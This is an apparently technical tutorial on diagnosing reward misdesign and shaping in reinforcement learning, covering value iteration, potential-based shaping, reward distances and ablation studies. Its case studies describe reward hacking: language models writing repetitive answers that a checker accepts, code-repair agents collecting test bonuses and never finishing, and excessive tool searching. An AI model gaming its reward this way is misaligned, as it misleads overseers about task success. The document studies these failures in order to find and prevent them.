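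*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* calculates returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers it examines used discounting in training. It argues that undiscounted returns are generally the right way to define a task whose episodes end. That makes sense for judging whether a reward describes good driving, but the discount used in training is the right one for explaining what an agent learned.

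### When the task reward misjudges the exploit

The sign table depends on R scoring both behaviours correctly. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, rewards for a correct answer are hard to exploit when the program that checks the answers is trustworthy.

In one run by Cheng and colleagues, the model began at training step 361 to write long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct, and accuracy collapsed within five steps. R was rewarding the behaviour that ruined the run, but the table could not have identified R as the cause, because the task gap between a repetitive solution and a concise correct one is zero. The researchers tried giving no reward to solutions with a high repetition score, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the score didn't detect.

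The designer should therefore put the success metric next to the three returns. If the metric ranks the suspect behaviour below the intended one and R doesn't, R needs repair regardless of the shaping gap.

Human judgment provides another check. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares a car that stays safely parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine published reward functions for which the researchers could estimate both returns, seven gave the drive that crashed a higher return.

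The other two failed a stricter version of the test. The researchers added a successful drive and calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked scored higher. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, though one was for a racing game. Most of these rewards mixed shaping with the task, so a wrong ranking doesn't identify which term is at fault. Scoring the same drives under R alone would narrow it down.

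The preference score tested in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, turns such comparisons into a single number. A person ranks pairs of behaviours, and the designer ranks the same pairs by return. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. It runs from −1 to 1. In the paper's example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably reverse those two and agree on the other five pairs, giving a coefficient of 4/6, or about 0.67.

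To find which term the exploit comes from, the designer can calculate the coefficient for R and again for R + F. A high value for R and a lower one for R + F would suggest that the exploit comes from the shaping term, while a low value for R would suggest that it comes from the base objective.

The pairs have to include the exploit, and even then the average can hide an error in how the reward ranks it. A full ranking of 12 episodes contains 66 pairs. If the reward wrongly places an exploit above one successful episode and orders every other pair correctly, the coefficient is still 0.97. The designer should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the coefficient.

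Twelve episodes may be enough for a general check. In the Hungry Thirsty grid world, coefficients from 12 episodes correlated strongly with those from 1,200. The researchers took episodes from agents partly trained on different rewards so that the behaviour would vary. Episodes from one agent could miss errors in situations the agent never reached.

The moon-lander study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* suggests that the coefficient helps even when people can already see the returns. All eleven participants saw the return of each episode in 15 ranked pairs, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five participants' rewards. With so few people, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

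People can also rank behaviours wrongly. The same paper notes that they may find it easy to compare very different episodes but struggle with similar ones. They are therefore likely to struggle when an exploit resembles success. If the person ranking the episodes can't see that a block is upside down, the coefficient will be calculated as if their mistaken ranking were correct.

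## Computing the best policy with and without the shaping term

The designer has to choose which saved episodes to compare, and a poor choice can give the wrong answer. In a small enough model, the designer can instead compute the best policy twice, once under R and once under R + F. This involves no training, so luck and poor exploration can't affect the result.

Let π* be a best policy under R and π⁺ a best policy under R + F. The designer measures how much the shaping term has moved the optimum by the regret of π⁺ under R:

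regret = J(π*) − J(π⁺)

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π counted from R alone. If the regret is zero, an agent that learned R + F perfectly would do as well on the task reward as one that learned R perfectly. Booth and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to check the rewards that their participants wrote for Hungry Thirsty.

### Solving the four-cell world twice

Value iteration is the standard way to compute a best policy when the model is small. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the best return available from each state, starting at zero. Each sweep replaces every estimate with

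V(s) ← max over actions a of E[reward + γV(s')]

where E is the average over possible next states. Every sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. The best policy takes the action with the highest value in each state.

In the four-cell world, three sweeps are enough for R alone. They give 1 at D, 0.9 at C and 0.81 at S, and the best policy walks right. Under R + F, with the bonus of 0.3 for entering C, the estimates develop like this:

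| Sweep | V(S) | V(C) | V(D) | Better move at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | On to G |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 | On to G |
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.11 | Back to C |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.11 | Back to C |
| Limit | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.58 | Back to C |

After two sweeps, the estimates cover only two steps, and finishing at the goal, G, looks best. From the third sweep on, the agent does better by turning back at D, one step from G.

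To find how large the bonus must be for this to happen, call it b and put the agent at C. If it walks on to G, it earns the task reward on its second step, which is worth γ. If it steps away and comes back forever, it earns b on every second step:

γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb / (1 − γ²)

Looping is better than leaving when γb / (1 − γ²) > γ, which simplifies to b > 1 − γ² = 0.19. After each lap the agent is back at C with the same choice, so doing a few laps and then leaving can't beat the better of looping forever and leaving immediately.

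Starting from S, the best policy under R reaches G on its third step and earns a return of γ² = 0.81. The loop earns nothing under R, so its regret is 0.81.

The threshold depends heavily on γ. If a designer raises γ to 0.99 to give later rewards more weight, the threshold becomes 0.0199, and a bonus of 0.02 is then large enough to exploit.

R + F can have more than one best policy, and the regret may depend on which one the solver returns. In the limit, both moves from C are worth 1.42, but none of the tied policies reaches G, and all have a regret of 0.81. With a bonus of exactly 0.19, every policy earns 1 from S, and the regret can be anything from 0 to 0.81. To find the range, the designer can keep only the moves that tie for best under R + F and solve again under R, once for the highest return and once for the lowest.

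The designer should also run both best policies and check them with the success metric, because zero regret doesn't mean that R is right.

| Best policy under R | Best policy under R + F | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task | Doesn't | Shaping artifact |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | Base flaw, perhaps with a shaping artifact as well |
| Doesn't | Does the task | The shaping hides a base flaw |
| Does the task | Does the task | Any exploit lies outside the model, or the agent failed to learn |

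### Building a model small enough to solve

Value iteration needs a reward and a set of transition probabilities for every state and action. A designer can specify these for a grid world, but not for a robot with a camera. For the robot, the designer can instead write a simplified model that keeps the reward terms, the places where the robot earns them and the approximate travel times between those places.

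The state must include everything that the reward code depends on. If the designer limits the bonus for C to once per episode, the state needs a flag for whether the agent has already earned it. With that flag, walking to G is again the best policy, because the agent passes through C on the way. If there is a time limit, the state must also include the number of steps left.

A simplified model can leave out what the agent exploits. If a model of Popov and colleagues' stacking task treats each brick as a point, no policy in it can flip a brick. The calculation would then find no exploit in a reward that fails on the simulated arm. A result that does show an exploit is easier to trust, because the designer can take the looping policy from the small model and try it by hand in the full environment.

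### Checking a single policy

If the designer already has the suspect policy π, they can check whether it is optimal under R without searching for a better one. They compute its value V(s) under R in every state, which takes one set of linear equations, and then test whether

V(s) ≥ E[R(s, a, s') + γV(s')]

for every state s and action a. In words, the agent can't gain by taking any other action once and then returning to π. A policy that passes everywhere is optimal.

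Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a matrix form of this condition to work out which rewards could explain an observed policy. For a reward that depends only on the current state, it is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R is the vector of rewards by state, P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, P_a is the matrix for taking action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the vector of state values, and the inequality must hold in every entry.

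The loop around C has value 0 under R in every cell. Stepping from D to G earns 1, so the condition fails at D and the loop isn't optimal under R.

If a policy passes the test but doesn't do the task, R has a flaw that no change to the shaping term will remove. A failure is less informative, because R may still be at fault. For example, a robot that wastes a second before exploiting a flawed R will fail the test, because it could have exploited R sooner.

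### The telescoping sum

Solving twice answers the question for one task reward in one environment. The designer can also examine the form of F. If F is potential-based and each episode ends with a potential of zero, it can't move the optimum under any task reward. The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Take an episode of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and write out the discounted shaping reward for each step:

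```
step 1:     γΦ(s₁) −   Φ(s₀)
step 2:    γ²Φ(s₂) −  γΦ(s₁)
step 3:    γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)
```

The scores of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In an episode of T steps, the same cancellation leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the final score is zero, every policy's return from a given start state shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). This preserves the ranking of all policies, so Ng and colleagues' result extends to near-optimal policies. A policy with a regret of 0.05 under R has the same regret under R + F.

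Shaping can change the best policy if final states have nonzero potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent's current state has a potential of 0, so the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The second state therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

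Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but found that this doesn't help, because the states just before the end could differ in potential in the same way. The fix is to set Φ to zero in whatever state the episode ends. This applies only to that episode, and the same state can keep its usual potential when the agent just passes through it.

When an episode stops at a time limit, the right value of Φ at the cut-off depends on the training code. Φ should be zero if the code treats the cut-off as a real end, but should keep its usual value if the code adds an estimate of future reward as though the episode continued. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* keeps the usual value at a limit of 324 steps with γ = 0.99. The leftover term is then at most 0.04 times the largest potential, so the choice makes little difference in that study.

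A constant bonus per step is a less obvious case of the same problem. A bonus of c is potential-based, with Φ(s) = −c / (1 − γ) in every state. If episodes never end, the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return. In the four-cell world, the episode ends at G, where this potential isn't zero. A bonus above 0.11 per step makes wandering forever better than finishing.

The derivation also assumes that Φ stays fixed, and Bahrpeyma states the classical guarantee for potentials that don't change over time. If the designer updates Φ during an episode, a score cancels only if one step subtracts the same number that the previous step added.

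### Fitting a potential to the shaping term

Shaping code rarely comes with a potential, but the designer can look for one. Each possible move gives one equation,

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = F(s, a, s'),

with one unknown score for each non-final state and zero for the final ones. There are usually more moves than states, so the designer solves for the scores by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. The error that remains on each move is the residual.

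The four-cell world has five moves, if the agent can only go right from S:

| Move | F | Best potential-based fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to C | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| C to S | 0 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| C to D | 0 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| D to C | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| D to G | 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

No potential function fits the shaping rewards exactly. The move from D to G would require a potential of 0 at D, and the move from C to D would then require a potential of 0 at C. The move from D back to C should therefore earn a shaping reward of 0, but it earns 0.3. Even the best fit leaves 53% of the sum of squared shaping rewards unexplained.

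If every residual is zero, F can't change the best policy. If some are not, Ng and colleagues' theorem implies only that F may change it. For example, lowering the bonus to 0.1 shrinks every number in the table by the same factor, so the unexplained share stays at 53%, but the best policy is still to walk to G.

Very small residuals limit the regret. If every residual is at most e in absolute value, the part of F that isn't potential-based can add or subtract at most e / (1 − γ) over an episode, so the regret can't exceed 2e / (1 − γ). With e = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.02. For the table, it is about 3.5, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 0.81.

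The designer can sharpen the test by allowing a multiple of R in the fit. Doubling the task reward doesn't change which policy is best, so a shaping term that partly copies R is harmless to that extent. The equation becomes

F(s, a, s') = kR(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

with k as one more unknown. In the four-cell world, this version fits exactly, with k = −1.58, Φ = −1.58 at S and D, and Φ = −1.42 at C. R + F therefore equals −0.58R plus a potential-based term. An agent trained on it has the same incentives as one that pays a penalty for reaching G. For a bonus of any size, k is −b / 0.19, so the multiplier on R turns negative exactly when b passes 0.19.

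An exact fit is rarely possible in a larger environment. If the residuals are large, the designer has to go back to computing the best policy with and without the shaping term.

Fitting a potential to recorded episodes instead of a full list of moves can make F look potential-based when it isn't. Any episode that never visits the same state twice fits some potential perfectly, whatever F is. For example, a potential of −0.3 at S and 0 elsewhere matches the bonus on the walk from S to G. Only moves that close a loop or join two routes can reveal that no potential fits, so the data must include them even if the trained agent rarely makes them.

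That fitted potential is still useful for repairing the shaping term. It adds 0.3 for going from S to C, as the original bonus does, but subtracts 0.27 for going back from C to S and adds nothing for going from D to C.

### What loops should pay

Loops offer a quick check by hand. If an agent leaves state s and returns to it after n steps, the telescoping sum gives a potential-based shaping return of

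(γⁿ − 1)Φ(s)

Without discounting, a potential-based term sums to zero around any loop, so a loop with a non-zero total shows that the term is not potential-based. With discounting, a potential-based term can give a positive total around a loop. Under the repaired bonus, going from S to C and back earns 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.057. Each further lap is worth 0.81 times the one before, so looping forever earns 0.3 in shaping reward, the same as walking to G.

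With discounting, the designer has to check whether different routes imply the same score for a state. In the original version, one lap from S earns 0.3 in two steps, which implies Φ(S) = 0.3 / (0.81 − 1) = −1.58. The walk to G also earns 0.3, but it ends at a score of zero, so it implies Φ(S) = −0.3. These values differ, so the bonus isn't potential-based.

The undiscounted check is enough for the circling bicycle from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, and the goal lies outside the bicycle's circle. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer and then 40 metres further away, so each lap gives a reward of 40. With a radius of 50 metres, each lap gives 100. A potential-based reward would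 total zero over a lap of either circle.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives the general formula for bonuses that reward every rise in Φ but do not penalize falls. Around a loop, these bonuses add up to half of the total up-and-down movement in Φ. Ng and colleagues likewise traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that were not potential-based.

A positive total reward per lap doesn't prove that circling was the best policy, because the best policy also depends on the discount factor and the reward for arriving.

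### Distances between reward functions

A reward distance measures the difference between two reward functions as a single number, ignoring any potential-based difference. A designer can compute one between R and R + F. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced the best-known reward distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form:

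C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from a distribution that the designer picks, and E is the average over those draws. If we put γΦ(s') − Φ(s) in place of R, all the terms cancel and C is zero, so adding a potential-based term to a reward doesn't change its standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves and reports

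√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC therefore ignores changes of scale, added constants and potential-based shaping.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance limits the regret from optimising one reward when the other is the true one. In their experiments, the distance was correctly zero for equivalent rewards that two other methods treated as different. The distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in environments they hadn't used to compute the distance.

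A zero EPIC distance between R and R + F is good evidence that the shaping is harmless, unless F includes a constant bonus per step. EPIC ignores added constants, but in a task that can end, such a bonus can teach the agent never to finish.

A large distance is weaker evidence. Suppose F adds 100 for jumping straight from S to G, which no agent in the four-cell world can do. EPIC samples the start and end of each move independently, so it would include this jump and the distance would be large, even though the best policy would be the same. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies a related problem with learned reward models. EPIC evaluates them on moves unlike any in their training data, where their outputs are inaccurate.

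Small distances can mislead too. Suppose the reward code uses only the cell the agent enters, and the sample covers all four cells equally. Raising the bonus from 0.18 to 0.20 increases the EPIC distance between R and R + F only from 0.089 to 0.100, but the best policy switches from walking to G to never reaching it.

*STARC* (Skalse et al., 2023) addresses this weakness. It calls a distance sound if a small value guarantees a small regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and it proves that no distance of EPIC's kind is sound. For example, two reward functions can be exact opposites on every possible move but assign the same huge reward to moves that can't happen. The impossible moves then dominate the correlation and make the rewards look nearly identical, although the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

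STARC distances use the environment's actual transition probabilities. They remove potential-based differences between two reward functions and any differences that average out over the possible next states, rescale what is left to a standard size, and measure the distance between the results. In the four-cell world, a STARC distance is zero for any bonus below 0.19 and at its maximum for any bonus above 0.19, because R + F then behaves like a negative multiple of R.

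A designer who knows the transition probabilities of a small model can usually solve for the best policies directly and see both what they do and how much return they lose. Reward distances are more useful for screening many candidate shaping terms or for comparing rewards in settings too large to solve.

### From the best policy to the learned one

An optimal policy describes what an agent would do if it had learned perfectly. With a bonus of 0.20, the loop yields 1.05 and the walk yields 1.01, but an agent that finds G first may keep walking there and never discover the loop. Shaping can also leave the optimal policy unchanged and still prevent the agent from learning it.

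Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial action values come from the potential. So the potential acts as a first guess about how good each state is. The ideal guess is the state's true optimal value. Ng and colleagues noted that the shaped problem then has an optimal value of zero in every state and is easy to learn. A misleading guess slows learning because the agent has to correct it.

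*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* tested several shaping terms that use distance to a goal on two 9 × 9 grid tasks, each with a barrier across the middle that has one gap. In SimpleCrossing the barrier is a wall, and in LavaCrossing it is lava, which ends the episode with no reward. The agent had no memory and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid. The researchers trained it with PPO for 3 million steps per run, with 10 runs per condition and 160 in total, and chose their main comparisons in advance.

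One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and another used the length of the shortest open path. Both were zero at the goal and in the lava. A third shaping term rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance and did not penalize increases, like the first bicycle reward. The main measure was the average success rate over all of training, so a score of 1 would mean success from the start.

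| Task and view | Reward | Average success over training | Final success | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | Sparse | 0.56 | 76% | 1 of 10 |
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 61% | 3 of 10 |
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 93% | 0 of 10 |
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | One-sided bonus | 0.00 | 0% | 10 of 10 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | Sparse | 0.94 | 96% | 0 of 10 |
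| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | Straight-line potential | 0.82 | 93% | 0 of 10 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.65 | 68% | 3 of 10 |

The one-sided bonus failed in all 20 of its runs across the two tasks, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. Stepping back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including the turns, and repeating this forever earns about 2.0 in discounted bonuses. The task reward is at most 1, so the looping seems to come from the shaping term.

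Adding either potential to the sparse reward leaves the best policy nearly unchanged, apart from a small effect at the time limit, but the agents learned very differently. On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one with both view sizes. It also beat the sparse reward, clearly with the smaller view (corrected p = 0.007) and only just with the larger one (p = 0.0499). The unshaped agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap, and the shortest path leads through it. On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, agents learned significantly more slowly with the straight-line potential than without shaping.

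Setting the potential to zero in final states preserves the optimal policy, but it also created a hazard during training. Both potentials are negative in all other states, so stepping into lava raises the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for entering the lava and at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over a whole episode this makes no difference, because dying and reaching the goal give the same shaping return and only the goal gives the task reward. But an agent early in training responds to the immediate reward. In the first 500,000 steps with the 7 × 7 view, 53% of episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% under the sparse reward.

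The three failed runs on SimpleCrossing with the shortest-path potential were learning failures, because the agents were earning less discounted return than they could have. A designer reading the reward log could easily mistake them for a shaping artifact, since episodes that ran out of time collected between 2.51 and 2.77 in undiscounted reward, while successful episodes collected at most 2.14. After discounting, the two kinds of episode earn almost the same shaping return, and the task reward favours reaching the goal.

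The undiscounted gap arises because a potential-based reward has two parts:

F = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

The first part rewards progress toward the goal. When Φ is negative, the second part adds a small positive reward on every step, even if the agent only turns in place. An agent that stays at its starting distance from the goal collects 3.24 from the second part over 324 steps.

The researchers suspected that these shaping rewards caused the loops, so they added 1 to the potential everywhere except in final states, which turned the rewards into small penalties. Two of ten new runs still never learned, and the trained agents looped about as often as before. The researchers suggest that the agent may be unable to estimate the shaped values from such a small view, or that PPO's reward normalisation may have changed the strength of the shaping, but they tested neither explanation. They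 used only one set of PPO settings and two small tasks, so it remains unknown how often potential-based shaping fails in this way.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, which is a practical advantage when replacing a bonus that has already caused an exploit.

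## Removing terms and training again

A computed optimum shows what a reward favours, but most environments are too large to solve, and most agents learn imperfectly. An ablation tests more directly whether a term causes a behaviour. The researcher removes the term, trains a new agent and checks whether the behaviour comes back. This takes more compute than any of the tests so far, and the results are easy to misread.

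### Choosing what to remove

Suppose F is the sum of eight shaping terms, and the designer trains five agents under each reward. Each agent gets its own random seed, which fixes the random numbers used in its training.

| Design | Question it answers | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all shaping | Does the exploit need any shaping? | 10 |
| Drop one term at a time from R + F | Does it need this term when the others are present? | 45 |
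| Add one term at a time to R | Can this term cause it without the others? | 45 |
| Vary one term's weight over five values | How strong must the term be? | 25 |
| Train on every combination | Which terms matter together? | 1,280 |

It makes sense to remove all the shaping first. If the exploit disappears and the agent does the task, the fault is in F. The designer can then remove half the terms, then a quarter, and find a single culprit among eight in about three rounds. This shortcut works only if one term is responsible by itself. (Some agents learn nothing at all from a sparse reward, and then this design gives no answer.)

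A weight sweep can miss a term's influence if its range is too narrow. In the four-cell world, the best policy changes when the bonus passes 0.19. The agent would loop at 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, so a sweep over those values would wrongly suggest that the size of the bonus doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues also found a range in which lowering the weight of their length reward made little difference. Once they gave that reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

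### Seeds and the success metric

Suppose three agents trained with a term all show the exploit, and three trained without it don't. If the term made no difference, a split this clean, in one direction or the other, would still have 2 chances in 20 of occurring. Five agents per group reduce this to 2 in 252, or 0.8%. A designer who tests eight terms needs a stricter threshold, because one may appear to cause the exploit by chance. Dividing the usual 5% by eight gives 0.6%, which requires six agents per group.

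The designer can't compare the agents by their training returns, because the ablation changes what the return measures. An agent that walks to G earns 0.96 with a bonus of 0.15 and 0.81 without it, though it behaves identically. The success metric has to stay the same in every run.

Retraining without a term also has to include a measure of performance on the task itself. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a bonus for calling software tools raised a computer-using agent's use of them on spreadsheet tasks from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 training steps. Across 48 held-out tasks, the agent gained no lasting successes. If the researchers had measured only tool use, the bonus would have looked like an improvement.

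The number of test questions matters as well as the number of seeds. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models on a small budget, gives the 95% margin of error for an accuracy near 50% as 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. The margin for the difference between two agents is about 1.4 times as large. One of Verma's agents scored 66.7% on a set of about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a set of 500.

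### A code-repair agent with eight shaping terms

In a 2026 Stanford course project, Luca Wheeler and Jack Lofwall compared three rewards for an agent that repairs Python programs. The agent used a fixed language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write code. They trained only a tiny network, with 6,729 parameters, to choose the agent's next action. The available actions were inspecting the program, running the tests, ending the episode, and prompting the language model for an edit, a new test, a critique or a revision. Each episode lasted at most 20 actions.

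The sparse reward was 1 if the agent ended the episode with its tests passing, and 0 otherwise. The cost-aware reward subtracted a small amount at the end for the text generated and the tests run. The shaped reward added eight terms to the sparse one:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each reduction of one in the number of failing tests | +0.05 |
| New valid test | +0.05 |
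| New test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Ending the episode without testing | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Redundant new tests | −0.02 |

They trained five agents on each reward for about 4,000 steps each and tested them on 29 held-out problems. The pass rates below are averages that exclude the extreme seeds, and the other figures come from late in training.

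| | Sparse | Cost-aware | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pass rate | 0.736 | 0.782 | 0.000 |
| Share of actions that ran tests | 8–9% | 8% | 31% |
| Share of actions that ended the episode | 15% | 19% | 4% |
| Average episode length | 6.4 | 5.2 | 14.5 |

All five shaped agents finished with a pass rate of zero, though four of them had solved 80–90% of a smaller test set about a seventh of the way through training. The fifth never solved anything. Wheeler and Lofwall conclude that the agents learned to collect bonuses for testing and avoided the one action that could earn the task reward.

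Comparing the shaped and sparse rewards is a remove-all ablation, and the result is as clear as five seeds allow. The worst sparse agent passed 69% of the problems. The evidence that the cost-aware reward is better than the sparse one is much weaker, since the difference is little more than one problem in 29 and the two groups' scores overlap.

The exact zeros may be partly due to the final evaluation being deterministic. During training, the agents sampled actions from their learned probabilities. If each agent always took its most probable action in the evaluation, an agent that ended episodes only 4% of the time in training may never have ended an episode there.

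The experiment doesn't show which of the eight terms was at fault, because Wheeler and Lofwall did not drop them one by one. They did restrict the bonus for running tests, which had originally applied to every test run after an edit, to the first run after each edit. The agents still collapsed, and Wheeler and Lofwall took this to mean that the loophole was not confined to that bonus.

The bonus for reducing failing tests would be a good term to drop next. The table lists no matching penalty for breaking a passing test, so an agent could earn the bonus repeatedly by breaking and repairing the same code, as in the bicycle problem. The two bonuses for new tests may also be causing the exploit, because they are larger than the bonus that was restricted.

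Per-term returns would also help. Ending an episode successfully earns 1, so, ignoring discounting, a 20-step episode that the agent never chooses to end is worth more only if bonuses average more than 0.05 per step. If the agents collected less than that, their collapse was purely a learning failure that the shaping made likely, as with the flipped Lego brick.

The sparse agents can't show whether a stronger learner would find an exploit in R, because they had barely changed during training. Their choices were still 94.7% as spread out as uniformly random ones. Their late updates were also about 8,000 times smaller than the target size, but this alone doesn't show that they learned little, since the shaped agents changed a great deal and had roughly the same late update size. The language model by itself passed 79.3% of the problems in one attempt, so much of the sparse agents' success was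 probably due to the model.

### Changing when a term pays

Deleting a term is an imprecise test if the agent needs its guidance. The designer can instead keep the term and change the condition under which it gives reward.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a language model to decide which of two long answers was better, using search tools to check facts. The task reward was for a correct judgment. A shaping term with a weight of 0.5 rewarded choosing the right tools, but only if the judgment was also correct. They then trained three variants:

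| Change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the tool reward | The model avoided the tools, gave shorter responses and judged less accurately |
| Double its weight to 1 | No statistically significant change in accuracy |
| Pay it whether or not the judgment is correct | The model searched excessively, in training and in evaluation |

They describe the last result as reward hacking and suggest it probably happened because the model received a strong reward for its tool use even when its judgment was wrong. A correct judgment with good tool use still earned the most, but when the model couldn't judge a pair of answers, tool use was the only way to earn any reward. Removing the term would have stopped the excessive searching, but the model would then have hardly searched at all, so restoring the condition was the better fix.

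*FaithEyes* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model that reasons about images. When the tool reward depended on a correct answer, more of the model's tool calls failed and its tool use collapsed. An unconditional reward worked better. The paper explains that with the conditional reward, nothing rewarded the model for keeping its code working on questions that were too hard for it.

The difference may come from what each reward measured. *FaithEyes* rewards the proportion of tool calls that are helpful, which a model can't raise just by making more calls.

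Making a bonus conditional on success doesn't guarantee good tool use either. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), such a bonus raised the share of attempts that used a tool from about 20% to 100%. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) added 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool and kept the training budget and evaluation the same. Tool calls then helped more often but also did harm more often. *LexiHorizon* (2026) limits the incentive further with a bonus that depends on answer quality and stops growing after 30 calls.

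An ablation should change one thing at a time. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that stopped using tools when a tool-efficiency term gave the maximum score for using none. The researchers set that score to zero and added a separate bonus for using any tool. The model began using tools again, but either change alone might have been enough.

### When terms interact

Dropping terms one at a time can clear every term of blame even though the shaping is at fault. Suppose three separate terms in the four-cell world each pay a bonus for entering C. The agent loops if the bonuses still in the reward add up to more than 0.19. Assuming it learns the best policy, the ablations would give these results:

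| Size of each bonus | All three | Drop one | Add one to R | Remove all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Loops | Loops | Loops | Walks to G |
| 0.10 | Loops | Loops | Walks to G | Walks to G |
| 0.08 | Loops | Walks to G | Walks to G | Walks to G |

With bonuses of 0.30, each one is enough to cause the loop, so dropping any one changes nothing. With bonuses of 0.08, the loop needs all three, so dropping any one stops it and each looks like the only cause. In the middle row, dropping one term never stops the loop and adding one never starts it. Only removing several terms together shows that the shaping is responsible. For the same reason, the collapse after Wheeler and Lofwall's restriction doesn't rule out the bonus they restricted as a cause.

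With only two terms, the designer can afford every combination. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) did this while training a small language model to gain administrator access on deliberately misconfigured test machines. The task reward depended on gaining access. One shaping term was a bonus for succeeding in fewer rounds, where a round is one call to the model, and the other was a smaller bonus for using less computing time. Both applied only to successful attempts. The table gives success on held-out machines at the end of training:

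| | No round bonus | Round bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No time bonus | 83% | 75% |
| Time bonus | 87% | 79% |

The round bonus lowered success by 8 points in both rows, so there is no sign that the two terms interact. Each percentage comes from 100 attempts, which gives each 8-point difference a standard error of 5 to 6 points. Averaging the two differences reduces the standard error to about 4 points. The evidence against the round bonus is therefore borderline, even before allowing for differences between training seeds.

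The researchers suspect that the round bonus encouraged the model to try familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work. Success on the training machines stayed high under all four rewards, so measuring only those machines would not have revealed the drop in held-out success. The harm from the round bonus was also not yet visible at each reward's selected checkpoint, where held-out success was between 87% and 90%.

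Removing all the shaping terms can replace one failure with another. Verma trained a model to answer questions using a search tool. The task reward measured the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Four shaping terms rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text and penalised extra searches, repeated queries and badly formed tool calls. By step 1,000 the training reward was about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

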